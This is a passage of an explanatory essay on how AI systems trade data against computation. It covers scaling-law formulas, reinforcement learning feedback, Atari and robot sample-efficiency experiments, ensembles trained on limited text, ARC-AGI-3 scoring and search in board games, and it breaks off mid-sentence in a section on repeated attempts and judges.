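This calculation is impractical, though, because there are about 10<sup>30</sup> programs of 100 bits, and the number doubles with each extra bit. It is also uncomputable, because some programs run forever without producing anything and no general method can identify them all. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) predicts that any practical approximation will consider only some of the programs.

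Even this learner can struggle when only part of what it sees follows a simple rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of sorting films into black-and-white and colour. The labelling rule is simple but the films are complex, and the usual bound covers errors in predicting both the films and their labels. They proved a better bound for the labels alone, using a measure that gives small errors less weight. Without that weighting, the total error on the labels can grow forever, although very slowly.

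Prior knowledge reduces both the data and the computation a learner needs. If earlier experience supplies 900 bits of a 1,000-bit rule, only 100 bits remain to be found. The error bound falls from 693 to 69, and the number of candidate programs falls from about 2<sup>1000</sup> to 2<sup>100</sup>. It is therefore hard to compare the sample efficiency of two learners without knowing what each knew at the start.

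### How much data a larger model can save

For language models, researchers have measured part of this exchange. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. They fitted the results with a formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

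Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so for a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must train on less data. The loss is lowest when α*A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> = β*B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>. The size term is then β/α times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>.

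Now make the model infinitely large, so that the size term vanishes. The data term alone can rise to that sum without making the loss any worse, which means that the model can reach the same loss with less data. The saving is:

*D*<sub>before</sub> / *D*<sub>after</sub> = (1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>

Hoffmann and colleagues published exponents of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, which give a factor of about 8.5. Most of the saving comes early. The speeds in the table use Epoch AI's rule that a dense model's speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its size.

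| Model size | Data for the same loss | Training computation | Token speed on the same hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times larger | 3.7 times less | 2.7 times more | 3 times slower |
| 100 times larger | 6.0 times less | 17 times more | 10 times slower |
| 1,000 times larger | 7.3 times less | 137 times more | 32 times slower |
| Infinite | 8.5 times less | Infinite | – |

Saving data by enlarging a model therefore costs speed as well as computation.

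Later work has changed the exponents but not the general size of the answer. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a factor of 7.1. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that size and data interact, so increasing both together lowers the loss more than the original formula predicts. They raise the sum of the size and data terms to a power, which doesn't change the condition for the best balance, so the same calculation still applies. Their exponents for both versions of the formula, on two sets of training runs, give factors from 2.6 to 14.

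If α and β are equal, the factor is 2<sup>1/β</sup>, which reaches a thousand only when β falls to about 0.1. The lowest β in any of these fits is 0.24.

However, the calculation assumes that the starting model is the best size for its training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on extra data because it will be cheaper to run, and increasing the size of such a model could save more data. If the smaller model was trained on ten times the ideal amount of data for its size, an infinitely large model could reach the same loss with about 1/29 as much data.

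An infinite model also lies far outside the range of the experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted worst for models with very little data per parameter, and they left five such runs out of their main fit. Those runs had unusually high losses, so simply enlarging a model may save even less data than the formula implies.

Most importantly, the calculation holds the training method and the type of data fixed, so a better method could move the limit. For example, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a method that needs about one-fifth as much data when computation is unlimited.

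### The gap between models and people

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used this limit in 2026 to argue that scale alone cannot make models learn as well as people. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, by his estimate close to a million times as many. He reasons that if even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed only about tenfold, people must learn in a different and much better way.

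*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent years learning how objects move, what signs mean and what other people are likely to do. The essay describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues removed familiar visual cues from a simple video game, for example by disguising objects and hiding which surfaces a player could stand on. With the main cues hidden, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. This is good evidence that much of people's quick learning comes from what they already know, although the players could still draw on a lifetime of other knowledge.

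Driving gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, according to the essay, or 6.7 million hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. That is about 330,000 times the 20 hours of practice that Patel assumes for a teenager, but only about 70 times the waking hours in 16 years of life. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance system, which at the same speed is about 3,600 times those waking hours. Counting childhood removes most of the gap but still leaves a substantial one. These figures are imprecise because not every mile becomes training data, Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and much of childhood has little to do with driving.

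The essay's other explanations are weaker. One is that children take in far more than words. The essay estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the text used to train a leading model contains. This is more cautious than Yann LeCun's estimate because it assumes that each nerve fibre carries about an eighth as much. But Patel, and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes in a comment on the essay, both point out that people born blind or deafblind miss most of this information and still develop general intelligence. The amount of sensory data therefore can't explain much, although touching and moving things may teach a child what text cannot.

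Another explanation is the size of the brain. The essay estimates that the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, 15 times the rumoured parameter count of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If a synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is very uncertain, a model of that size would need only about four times less data under the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues. Patel is right that size explains little of a difference of thousands of times.

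Patel also rejects the idea that evolution did the training in advance. He notes that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes while a leading model takes up terabytes, so genes can't contain a trained brain. They might still contain good instructions for learning, such as what to find rewarding or interesting, but that would support his view that people learn by a better method.

A different problem is that his million-fold figure compares learners that end up with different knowledge. A leading model is trained on text about medicine, law and programming in many languages, far more than any one person could read. By 2022, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token, as the essay points out. Nobody has measured how much text a model would need to match just one person's knowledge, so the formula for loss can't show where people would fall on the curve.

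In his comments, Byrnes sets a fairer test. He writes that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author replied that there was a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of driving. That system would need over a thousand times as much memory as a Tesla's computer has. So even the more optimistic of the two expects better learning to require a great deal of computation.

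### One new skill

Patel's stronger argument compares models with educated adults, so it doesn't depend on childhood or evolution. An educated adult can learn a new programming language from one teacher or a book, while a model already trained on much of the internet still seems to need hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill. For example, companies advertise for specialists who can turn old documents into polished Word files. During training, the model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

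But what companies buy doesn't show how little data a model could manage with. A company that serves millions of customers has good reason to pay for more examples if they make its model slightly more reliable. It would also rather buy data than wait for a method that needs less.

Models can learn small skills from very little data. The LessWrong essay points out that a leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once, or follow a new notation after seeing one example. This is called in-context learning, because the model uses information in its current input without changing its parameters. It takes seconds, but the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it as notes or uses it for further training. In-context learning works best when the new skill is close to something the model already knows.

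Deeper skills, such as running an unusual laboratory or managing a particular company, may need months of varied experience. Patel's argument is most convincing for such skills, although nobody seems to have measured the gap. The essay agrees that current models lack a good way to keep learning after deployment.

### When the lessons arrive slowly

Needing more data slows an AI system most when it has to gather that data on the job. Suppose a person needs five attempts to get a chemical procedure right, an AI system needs 100, and each attempt takes a day. The person finishes in five days and the AI system in 100, even if it plans each attempt in a second.

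While it waits between one day's attempt and the next, the machine could write about 65 million tokens of analysis at 750 tokens per second. If that analysis let it learn as much from five attempts as it otherwise would from 100, it would catch up with the person. Using more computation to make up for less data is most useful in cases like this, where the extra computation adds almost nothing to the total time.

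Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries a task and training strengthens whatever led to a good score, can yield very little information per attempt. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord compares RL with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. In pre-training, each token provides up to 16 bits of information at first, and about 3 bits once the model predicts well. An attempt at a pass-or-fail task provides at most one bit, however long it takes.

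Ord estimated that a model used more than 10,000 tokens on a long reasoning problem. It gets at most one bit of information from the problem, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guessed that OpenAI's o3 model wrote about a million tokens. At 50 tokens per second, that takes 5.6 hours, and the model still gets at most one bit. Pre-training doesn't have this delay, because the text already exists.

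A model gets the full bit only when it succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate, the result is less surprising and carries about 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% it carries only 0.08. The last improvements in reliability can therefore take very many attempts. For month-long tasks, Ord quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman's phrase "one bit of learning per month".

The calculation gives a limit on the information in the final score, but Ord cautions against reading too much into it. Knowing whether a plan worked is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a website comment. A grader can also give partial credit, although Ord doubts that this would add more than a few useful bits. Patel thinks reinforcement learning has become the main way that models improve, despite its slow feedback.

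A person who runs a month-long project also learns from failed tests, complaints and missed deadlines, not just from a final score. An AI system could learn from these too, if its training method included them and used enough computation to work out what went wrong. Newman's phrase describes pass-or-fail training well, but it doesn't describe a limit on learning in general.

Waiting for the final result is harder to avoid. Running a thousand copies at once increases throughput but doesn't reduce latency, so a month-long project still takes a month to produce its first result, and ten such projects take ten months if each builds on the last.

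### Copies that share what they learn

Patel is skeptical about how models learn, but accepts that even extremely wasteful training can be worthwhile, because a company pays for it once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions. If a person needs 1,000 hours to learn a skill and a model needs a million, the model's practice averages one hour per copy across a million copies, while every new human worker still needs the full 1,000 hours.

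Copies of an AI system can also gather experience together. Ten thousand copies working for a day collect about 27 years of experience. If the system needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person, it learns in that day what a person would learn in ten days. As a rough rule, *n* copies of a system that needs *r* times as much experience learn *n*/*r* times as fast as one person.

In practice, the advantage is likely to be smaller. If 10,000 copies meet the same easy cases, they learn little more than one of them would. The developer also has to collect their experience, train on it and send out a new version, which may take days or weeks. People also share what they learn, through teaching and writing, although much more slowly than a company can copy a file.

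Pooling experience across copies of a model helps least when the experience is available in only one place or happens only once. A thousand copies can't each spend a year getting to know the same small company, or practise on a crisis that happens once. According to the LessWrong essay, people will probably keep an economic advantage where automation costs more than their wages and the work changes faster than developers can train a model to do it. The essay also argues that models could quickly replace people in many other jobs, even if they always needed 100 times as much data as people do.

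## Experiments that trade data against computation

Pooling experience across copies doesn't help a learner that can get only a few hours of experience. To find out how far computation can make up for the shortage, researchers fix either the amount of experience or a target score, then measure how much of the other resources a program needs. Each experiment takes many training runs, so most use games, simulated robots or small language models.

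### Two hours of Atari

Atari 100k is the best-known test of this kind. A program is limited to 100,000 steps, or about two hours at normal speed, in each of 26 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. A professional games tester set the human scores after about two hours of practice. Researchers rescale the results so that random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%.

DeepMind's influential 2015 program DQN reached a median of 96% on these games, but it needed about 925 hours of play for each. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which reached a median of 109% with one five-hundredth of the experience. Its mean score was 194%, but Breakout alone accounted for 55 of those percentage points. EfficientZero lost to the tester in 12 of the 26 games, sometimes by a wide margin. In Private Eye, it scored about 97 points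 to the tester's nearly 70,000.

EfficientZero learns a model of each game that predicts what will follow an action. Before every move, it uses this model to simulate 50 continuations. It also repeats the search on old play with the latest version of the model and trains on the improved moves. Over a whole run, it trains on each step of play about 300 times.

The most valuable change in EfficientZero gave it more to learn from each step. EfficientZero builds on MuZero, a DeepMind program that trained its model of the game only by predicting rewards, good moves and final results. EfficientZero also compares the state it predicted with the state that followed. Each state is a list of at least a few hundred numbers. Without this comparison, the median score fell from 109% to 34%. Toby Ord's limit of one bit per attempt applies to a pass-or-fail score, and a program that also learns from everything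 else it observes can learn far more from the same attempt.

EfficientZero reduced the experience needed to learn a game, but Ye and colleagues still trained it for seven hours on four GPUs to learn one game, while the human tester practised for two hours. This was much less computation than MuZero used, which was 12 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips.

Two years later, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, reached a similar level with much less hardware. Their program, BBF, has no model of the game and doesn't search ahead. It uses a larger network and makes eight training updates for every step of play, 32 times as many as DQN. The researchers also compared BBF's running time with those of three other programs, including IRIS, which learns inside its own simulation of the game, and SR-SPR, which BBF extends.

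| Program | Hardware | Clock time per game | Multiple of two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 4 GPUs, about 512 processor cores | 8.5 hours | 4 |
| BBF | Half an A100 GPU | 10 hours | 5 |
| SR-SPR | A quarter of an A100 | 24 hours | 12 |
| IRIS | Half an A100 | 1 week | 84 |

All four programs took longer than the person, although better hardware would narrow the gap. BBF makes 800,000 updates in a run, each starting from the parameters produced by the previous one. To finish in two hours, it would need to complete an update every 9 milliseconds. Running alone on a GPU, it takes about six hours, or 27 milliseconds per update. Newer chips could plausibly provide the threefold speedup, but adding more chips of the same kind might not.

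Better methods can also save both data and computation. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the median to 129% with 16 simulated continuations per move instead of 50. On a simulated walking robot, it used 47 million FLOP per decision, while TD-MPC2, another planning program, used 36 billion. This difference matters for a robot that has to decide quickly on a small onboard computer. However, TD-MPC2 scored higher when the robot had to run (781 points against 657). Both programs took about three hours to train.

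By this point Atari 100k had become a less useful test of the average program, but it still exposed weaknesses. EfficientZero V2 scored zero in Freeway, a road-crossing game in which the tester scored about 30. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, as of 2023 no program had matched the tester in all 26 games without playing for far more than two hours.

### How many updates per step

A program's update-to-data ratio is the number of training updates it makes for each step of experience. BBF's ratio is 8 and DQN's is 0.25. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) varied this ratio and measured how much experience and computation a program needed to reach a fixed score. They tested three value-based learning programs, in which a network estimates the total future reward that each action will bring, on 12 simulated robot tasks.

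The experience needed, *D*, followed a simple curve:

*D* = *D*<sub>min</sub> × (1 + (*c*/σ)<sup>*a*</sup>)

Here σ is the update-to-data ratio, and *D*<sub>min</sub> is the experience the program would still need with unlimited updates. The constants *c* and *a* determine how quickly extra updates reduce the experience needed. For four walking and running robots in the OpenAI Gym benchmark, *c* is 4.02 and *a* is 0.69. For one of them, the humanoid, *D*<sub>min</sub> is 180,000 steps.

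Computation is about 10 × *N* × *B* × σ × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *B* is the batch size, the number of stored steps in each update. The best batch size falls as σ rises, in proportion to σ<sup>−0.33</sup>, so computation grows more slowly than the number of updates.

To turn these amounts into time, suppose a real robot followed the humanoid's curve. It takes 20 steps per second, each update takes 5 milliseconds, and the robot stands still while the program trains.

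| Updates per step | Steps of experience | Total updates | Relative computation | Clock time in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650,000 | 650,000 | 1 | 9.9 hours |
| 2 | 471,000 | 943,000 | 1.2 | 7.9 hours |
| 4 | 361,000 | 1.4 million | 1.4 | 7.0 hours |
| 8 | 292,000 | 2.3 million | 1.8 | 7.3 hours |
| 16 | 249,000 | 4.0 million | 2.5 | 9.0 hours |

Going from one update per step to eight cuts the experience needed by more than half and raises computation by about 80%. That seems worthwhile whenever experience is slow or expensive to collect. But the reduction levels off, and no number of updates can bring the total below 180,000 steps, which is the top row's total divided by 3.6. Enlarging a language model also reduces the data it needs only up to a limit, a factor of about 8.5 in the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues.

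Clock time is lowest at about four updates per step. Beyond that, the extra training takes more time than it saves in collecting experience. If the program could train while the robot moved, the slower of the two activities would determine the total time, and eight updates per step would be fastest, at about 4 hours.

FLOP counts are a very misleading guide to these times. The top row needs about 340 trillion FLOP, which an A100 could do in roughly one second at its advertised speed. But the 650,000 updates have to happen in order, and at 5 milliseconds each they take 54 minutes.

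The trade-off between data and computation was quite different on the other benchmarks. On tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the network had about 4.9 million parameters instead of 150,000, one update per step required at most 55% more experience than the minimum. Extra updates could therefore reduce the experience needed by at most a factor of about 1.6. Isaac Gym simulates many robots at once and can quickly produce billions of steps, so there is little reason to do many updates per step. Rybkin and colleagues tested ratios there between one update per 1,024 steps and one per 65,536.

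Rybkin and colleagues also fitted the curve without the results at one end, and it still predicted those results reliably. The curve can therefore help predict new runs as well as summarize past ones. However, they estimated its shape jointly for all the tasks in each benchmark, so the figures for any single robot are approximate.

### Why extra updates can do harm

The curve applies when the researcher adjusts other settings along with the number of updates. Without those adjustments, a program that updates too often can perform worse than one that updates less often.

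A program that trains repeatedly on the same stored steps can overfit. It becomes accurate about those steps, but its behaviour keeps changing and takes it into situations that they don't cover well. Smaller batches reduce this problem because each stored step is then used less often.

Frequent updates can also damage the network's ability to keep learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. A value network's training targets combine the reward just received with the network's own estimate of future rewards, so the targets change as the network improves. Rybkin and colleagues found that many updates at a high learning rate (the size of each adjustment) made the network's parameters grow large, a sign that it may have trouble fitting later targets. They therefore lowered the learning rate as the number of updates rose.

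Every 40,000 updates, BBF replaces the last layers of its network with random values and moves the earlier layers halfway towards random ones. It then learns again from its stored experience. Although these resets destroy part of what the network has learned, BBF's scores fell sharply without them.

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, traced some of the overfitting to bad targets. They trained a second network that had no influence on the robot and only learned to reproduce the main network's targets. Even a large second network predicted poorly on steps it had not seen if the main network was small, while even a small one did fairly well if the main network was large. The small networks' overfitting therefore came mostly from the targets they produced for their own training.

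A larger network can also reduce the experience needed for training, and it makes larger batches safe. Fu and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more updates. Adding only updates required 26% more experience on average than the best mix, and increasing only network size required 11% more. The best mix varied between tasks, and their formula was off by about 18% when they applied it outside the range they had fitted.

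Widening the network also tends to add less training time than making more updates, because updates must run one after another, while a GPU can do most of a wider network's extra arithmetic in parallel. Fu and colleagues suggest starting with a larger network and only a mild increase in updates.

### Training language models on a fixed amount of text

Developers of language models also have reason to care about this trade-off, because text on the web grows by about 3% a year while the computation that companies use for pre-training grows about fourfold, according to estimates cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. In that paper, a group at Stanford University studies what a developer should do with a fixed amount of text and no limit on computation.

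The researchers used 200 million tokens of web text for their main experiments, which happens to match Dwarkesh Patel's estimate of how much language a person hears and reads by adulthood. They first tried training larger models and repeating the text more times. Both changes helped up to a point, then made the models worse. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

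The models were memorising the text. The researchers fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling every parameter towards zero so that only useful patterns survive. The usual value is 0.1, and the largest models did best at 3.2. With this change, larger models were consistently better, and the loss followed a simple formula:

*L* = 3.43 + 0.05/*N*<sup>1.02</sup>

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives a loss of 3.60 for a model with 300 million parameters and 3.47 for one with 1.4 billion. An infinitely large model would reach 3.43, so the largest model actually trained already had most of the benefit of increasing size.

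Training several models and averaging their predictions worked better than training a single larger one. Each model in such an ensemble starts from different random values and sees the text in a different order, so it may learn different patterns. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the predicted result for a single model of infinite size. The predicted loss for an ensemble with unlimited members was 3.34, and it fell to 3.27 when the researchers let each member overfit a little more.

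The paper's main result came from combining larger models with larger ensembles, which gave a loss that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match. This figure is the limit as both the size and the number of models go to infinity, so the full saving in text can't be reached in practice. The researchers extrapolated it from models of at most 1.4 billion parameters and ensembles of a few members. Based on the trend in their experiments, they expect a similar saving when training on more text.

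Achieving even part of the saving in data takes much more computation. A common rule for getting the most out of limited computation is to use 20 tokens of text per parameter, which for this text means a model of 10 million parameters. The researchers' 300-million-parameter model is 30 times as large and trains on the text 16 times, so training it takes 480 times as much computation as training the smaller model. An ensemble of eight takes 3,840 times as much, and probably more, since members of a large ensemble do best with extra passes over the text.

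The members can train at the same time on different chips, though, so training eight models need take no longer than training one. The ensemble doesn't have to be slow to use, either, because a single model can be trained to imitate it, a method called distillation. A 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement. A developer who uses an ensemble and distillation therefore needs the extra computation mostly during training, while a developer who builds one enormous model also needs it whenever the model runs.

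The saving in data was larger when the researchers gave existing models further training on mathematics. An ensemble that made repeated passes over 4 billion tokens did better than ordinary training on all 73 billion, which the researchers count as a 17.5-fold saving. Part of this may come from repetition in the data. If many of the 73 billion tokens repeat the same methods and kinds of problem, a model could do well without most of them even if it doesn't learn unusually fast.

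Cutting the data needed by a factor of five, or even seventeen, is useful to a company that is running out of text, but it would close very little of the million-fold gap that Patel describes.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

People usually learn a task by trying something, thinking about the result, and adjusting, rather than by going over the same two hours of experience hundreds of times. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether an AI system can learn this way in games it has never seen. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on the previous year, says they hope the benchmark will allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn through action.

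Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid and comes without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, which object they move and what counts as winning. Later levels are harder and require combining discoveries from earlier ones. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 games for the organisers' own evaluations, and 55 private games for a competition.

The score depends on how many actions the system takes, including those it spends on exploring. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that sets out the rules, compares this number with a human baseline, the upper-median result among people. *Schema* specifies that these people were playing for the first time. For each completed level, the score is:

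level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that matches the baseline scores 100%. One that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The score for a level can't exceed 115%, and later levels count for more than early ones.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) confirms that only actions in the game affect a system's score on ARC-AGI-3, so the system can reason for as long as its operator will pay for. The benchmark therefore measures how much a system can learn from scarce experience when the score doesn't penalize computation, but not how quickly it learns in real time.

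Suppose a person finishes a level in 20 actions and one minute. One model also takes 20 actions, but writes 1,000 tokens before each at 50 tokens per second. It scores 100% and needs nearly seven minutes. A second model takes 40 actions and writes 100 tokens before each at 750 tokens per second. It scores 25% and finishes in about five seconds. The second model is the faster learner in a game on a screen, but if every action were a day-long experiment, the first would finish 20 days sooner.

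The organisers ran a preview with six games in 2025. The best AI system, StochasticGoose, reached 12.58% action efficiency, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the ARC benchmarks. Over 1,200 people played more than 3,900 games and completed most of them. The survey concludes that AI systems lacked people's ability to learn on their own. This seems a fair description of the systems that entered, but the result is too old to be much evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

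The preview also had different rules, which did limit time. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that each entry had eight hours for three private games and could take up to ten actions per second. The ranking depended on levels completed, and the number of actions only broke ties. A fast program could therefore try up to 96,000 actions in a game, while a language model that thought for 20 seconds before each action would have managed only 480. These rules favoured systems that explored quickly over those that reasoned carefully, and StochasticGoose was a reinforcement learning program rather than a language model.

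A low score under the full rules can also have several causes. A system may fail to finish the later levels or use too many actions to finish them, and the score combines the two. It may also misread the grid. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that success in ARC-AGI-3 depends more on perception than on planning. If so, part of the gap between people and models comes from models' difficulty seeing shapes in a table of numbers, which people never have to do. The comparison is still more direct than most because people and AI systems play the same games without instructions, but they differ in what they knew beforehand.

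### From small experiments to work

All these experiments measured how much extra computation makes up for less data, but only in small systems. The networks in the update-to-data study by Rybkin and colleagues had at most a few million parameters, and the largest language model in the Stanford experiments had 1.4 billion. Leading models probably have trillions. None of the experiments measured how much computation a leading AI agent would need to learn a job from half as much experience.

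The rates could be better for such an agent because it starts with a great deal of knowledge and can reason about why something failed, while an Atari program starts with random parameters and has to learn even that a ball bounces. They could also be worse, because the agent's knowledge may mean that it already needs little more than the minimum experience for the job, as the larger networks seem to have done in the DeepMind Control Suite, in which case further computation would save little experience.

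Work also provides a different kind of experience from Atari, which gives frequent and exact feedback and lets a program store everything that appears on the screen. An agent that helps run a company sees only part of what happens, and a customer who leaves may never explain why. Going over this incomplete record 300 times would not recover the missing information.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel accepts that developers can prepare models in advance for the common tasks that make up much office work. But he expects slow learning to hold models back in jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day, including software engineering. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote the essay in 2026.

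According to Patel, AI companies plan to get around the problem by first automating AI research, then leaving the automated researchers to find a better way to learn. He doesn't say in the essay whether systems that need so much data could make that discovery.

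## Experiments that trade training against thinking time

A system can also use extra computation after training, when it answers a question or chooses a move. This needs no new experience, and it can make a modestly trained system perform like a much better trained one. But the system has to repeat the extra work with each use, and the user may have to wait.

### Searching ahead in board games

Chess programs of the 1990s evaluated positions with fairly crude rules and made up for it by examining millions of positions before each move. The same approach failed in Go, where there are far more possible moves and simple rules evaluate positions badly.

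DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, the following March. One of its neural networks suggested promising moves, and another estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo combined them with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations through many short simulations. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest value of:

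*Q* + *cP* / (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the average result that earlier simulations predicted for the move, *P* is the probability the network first gave it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The factor *c* sets how much the search favours rarely tried moves. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program evaluates that position and updates the averages for the moves that led to it.

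Each simulation uses the averages from earlier ones, so much of this work is serial. A program can run several simulations at once, but some will follow lines that it would have abandoned if it had waited for the results of the others.

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used a single network and learned only by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested it with and without search. They rated both versions on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. With 5 seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The network alone, playing its top-ranked move without looking ahead, reached 3,055. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap implies odds of about 200,000 to one that the version with search would win a game between them.

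### Training search into a fast network

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui had an Elo rating of 3,144 when it searched for 5 seconds per move on 176 GPUs. AlphaGo Zero's network, without any search, would be expected to win nearly four in ten games against it.

The network acquired much of this skill from search. In each training position, the program searched and recorded how strongly the search favoured each move. These preferences were usually better than the network's own, so training adjusted the network to match them. It also trained the network to predict the winner. Leaving out a small term that prevents overfitting, training minimised:

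(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

Here *z* is the game's result, *v* is the network's prediction of it, and π and *p* are the move probabilities from the search and the network, respectively. The program then combined the updated network with search again, which produced better games to learn from (DeepMind, 2017).

This took an enormous amount of search. In a three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, using 1,600 simulations and about 0.4 seconds for each move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is about 12 years of search, which fitted into three days because many games ran in parallel. Opponents of the finished network don't have to wait for any of this search.

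Jones (2021) measured how much search extra training can replace in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until it was examining only a single position. On the same hardware, a program that needs a minute of search per move could therefore match its own strength with about 4 seconds after ten times the training, and about 0.3 seconds after a hundred times.

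In 2023, Epoch AI extended these experiments and found that how much search a given amount of training can replace depends on how well the program plays. Larger networks alone could not reach near-perfect play, so at that level the program needed search however much training it had.

### Reasoning, repeated attempts and checking

A language model can work longer on an answer by writing out its reasoning first. Each pass through the model's layers allows a fixed amount of serial work, and a model that answers at once gets only one pass before its first token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, it can do about a thousand times as much serial work, because each token can carry an intermediate result to the next pass. The passes run almost entirely one after another, so the delay grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

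Repeated attempts can run in parallel. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer. With 300 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. The attempts use 300 times as much computation as one, but with enough chips they take only as long as the slowest attempt, plus the time to check the answers.

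Checks can also run in parallel, since each answer is checked separately. But if the model uses the result of a check to correct its answer, the next attempt has to wait for that check. A coding agent that writes code, runs the tests and fixes what failed works serially, and the delay includes the time spent running tests as well as generating tokens.

Some methods combine these approaches. Tree of Thoughts, for example, branches into several lines of reasoning, evaluates them, and continues the best ones. The branches can run in parallel, but each level of the tree can start only after the one above it is finished.

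### How much training each method can replace

Epoch AI compared several ways to trade training compute for inference compute. It measured how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) each trade could cover before becoming very inefficient. For example, 1.6 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 40.

| Method | Range in training | Range in inference | As performance rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | No change |
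| Tree search in Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 | Range vanishes near perfect play |
| Removing less useful parameters | About 1 | About 1 | Range grows slightly |
| Repeated attempts, costly checking | 1 | 1.45 | No change |
| Repeated attempts, cheap checking | 3 to 4 | 5 to 6 | Range grows |

When answers are easy to check, a model that makes up to a million times as many attempts could match one with 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. Epoch AI had seen a tradeoff this large only in programming problems and formal proofs, where a computer can check the answer. When answers are hard to check, making 28 times as many attempts can replace only a tenfold increase in training.

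Suppose the check in the example of the model that is right 1% of the time also accepts 1% of the wrong answers. Wrong answers are 99 times as common as right ones, so about half of the answers that pass are wrong. More attempts produce more answers that pass, but about half of them are still wrong. The model would need a better check or more training to improve further.

Epoch AI had low confidence in its figures for tasks where checking answers takes little computation, because it extrapolated over twice the range of its data. On an easier set of maths problems, additional attempts eventually stopped helping. Epoch AI also found too little data to estimate the range for written reasoning, which became the most important method soon afterwards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, later estimated in *Inference Scaling and the Future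 of Training Compute Thresholds* that written reasoning improved results on some maths and science benchmarks as much as about ten times the training computation would.

### When more attempts beat more training

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analysed the choice between extra attempts and extra training in a setting simple enough to solve with algebra. A program learns from noisy examples to predict a number. It then makes *k* guesses, and a judge picks one. If the judge is perfect and *k* is large, the average squared error is about:

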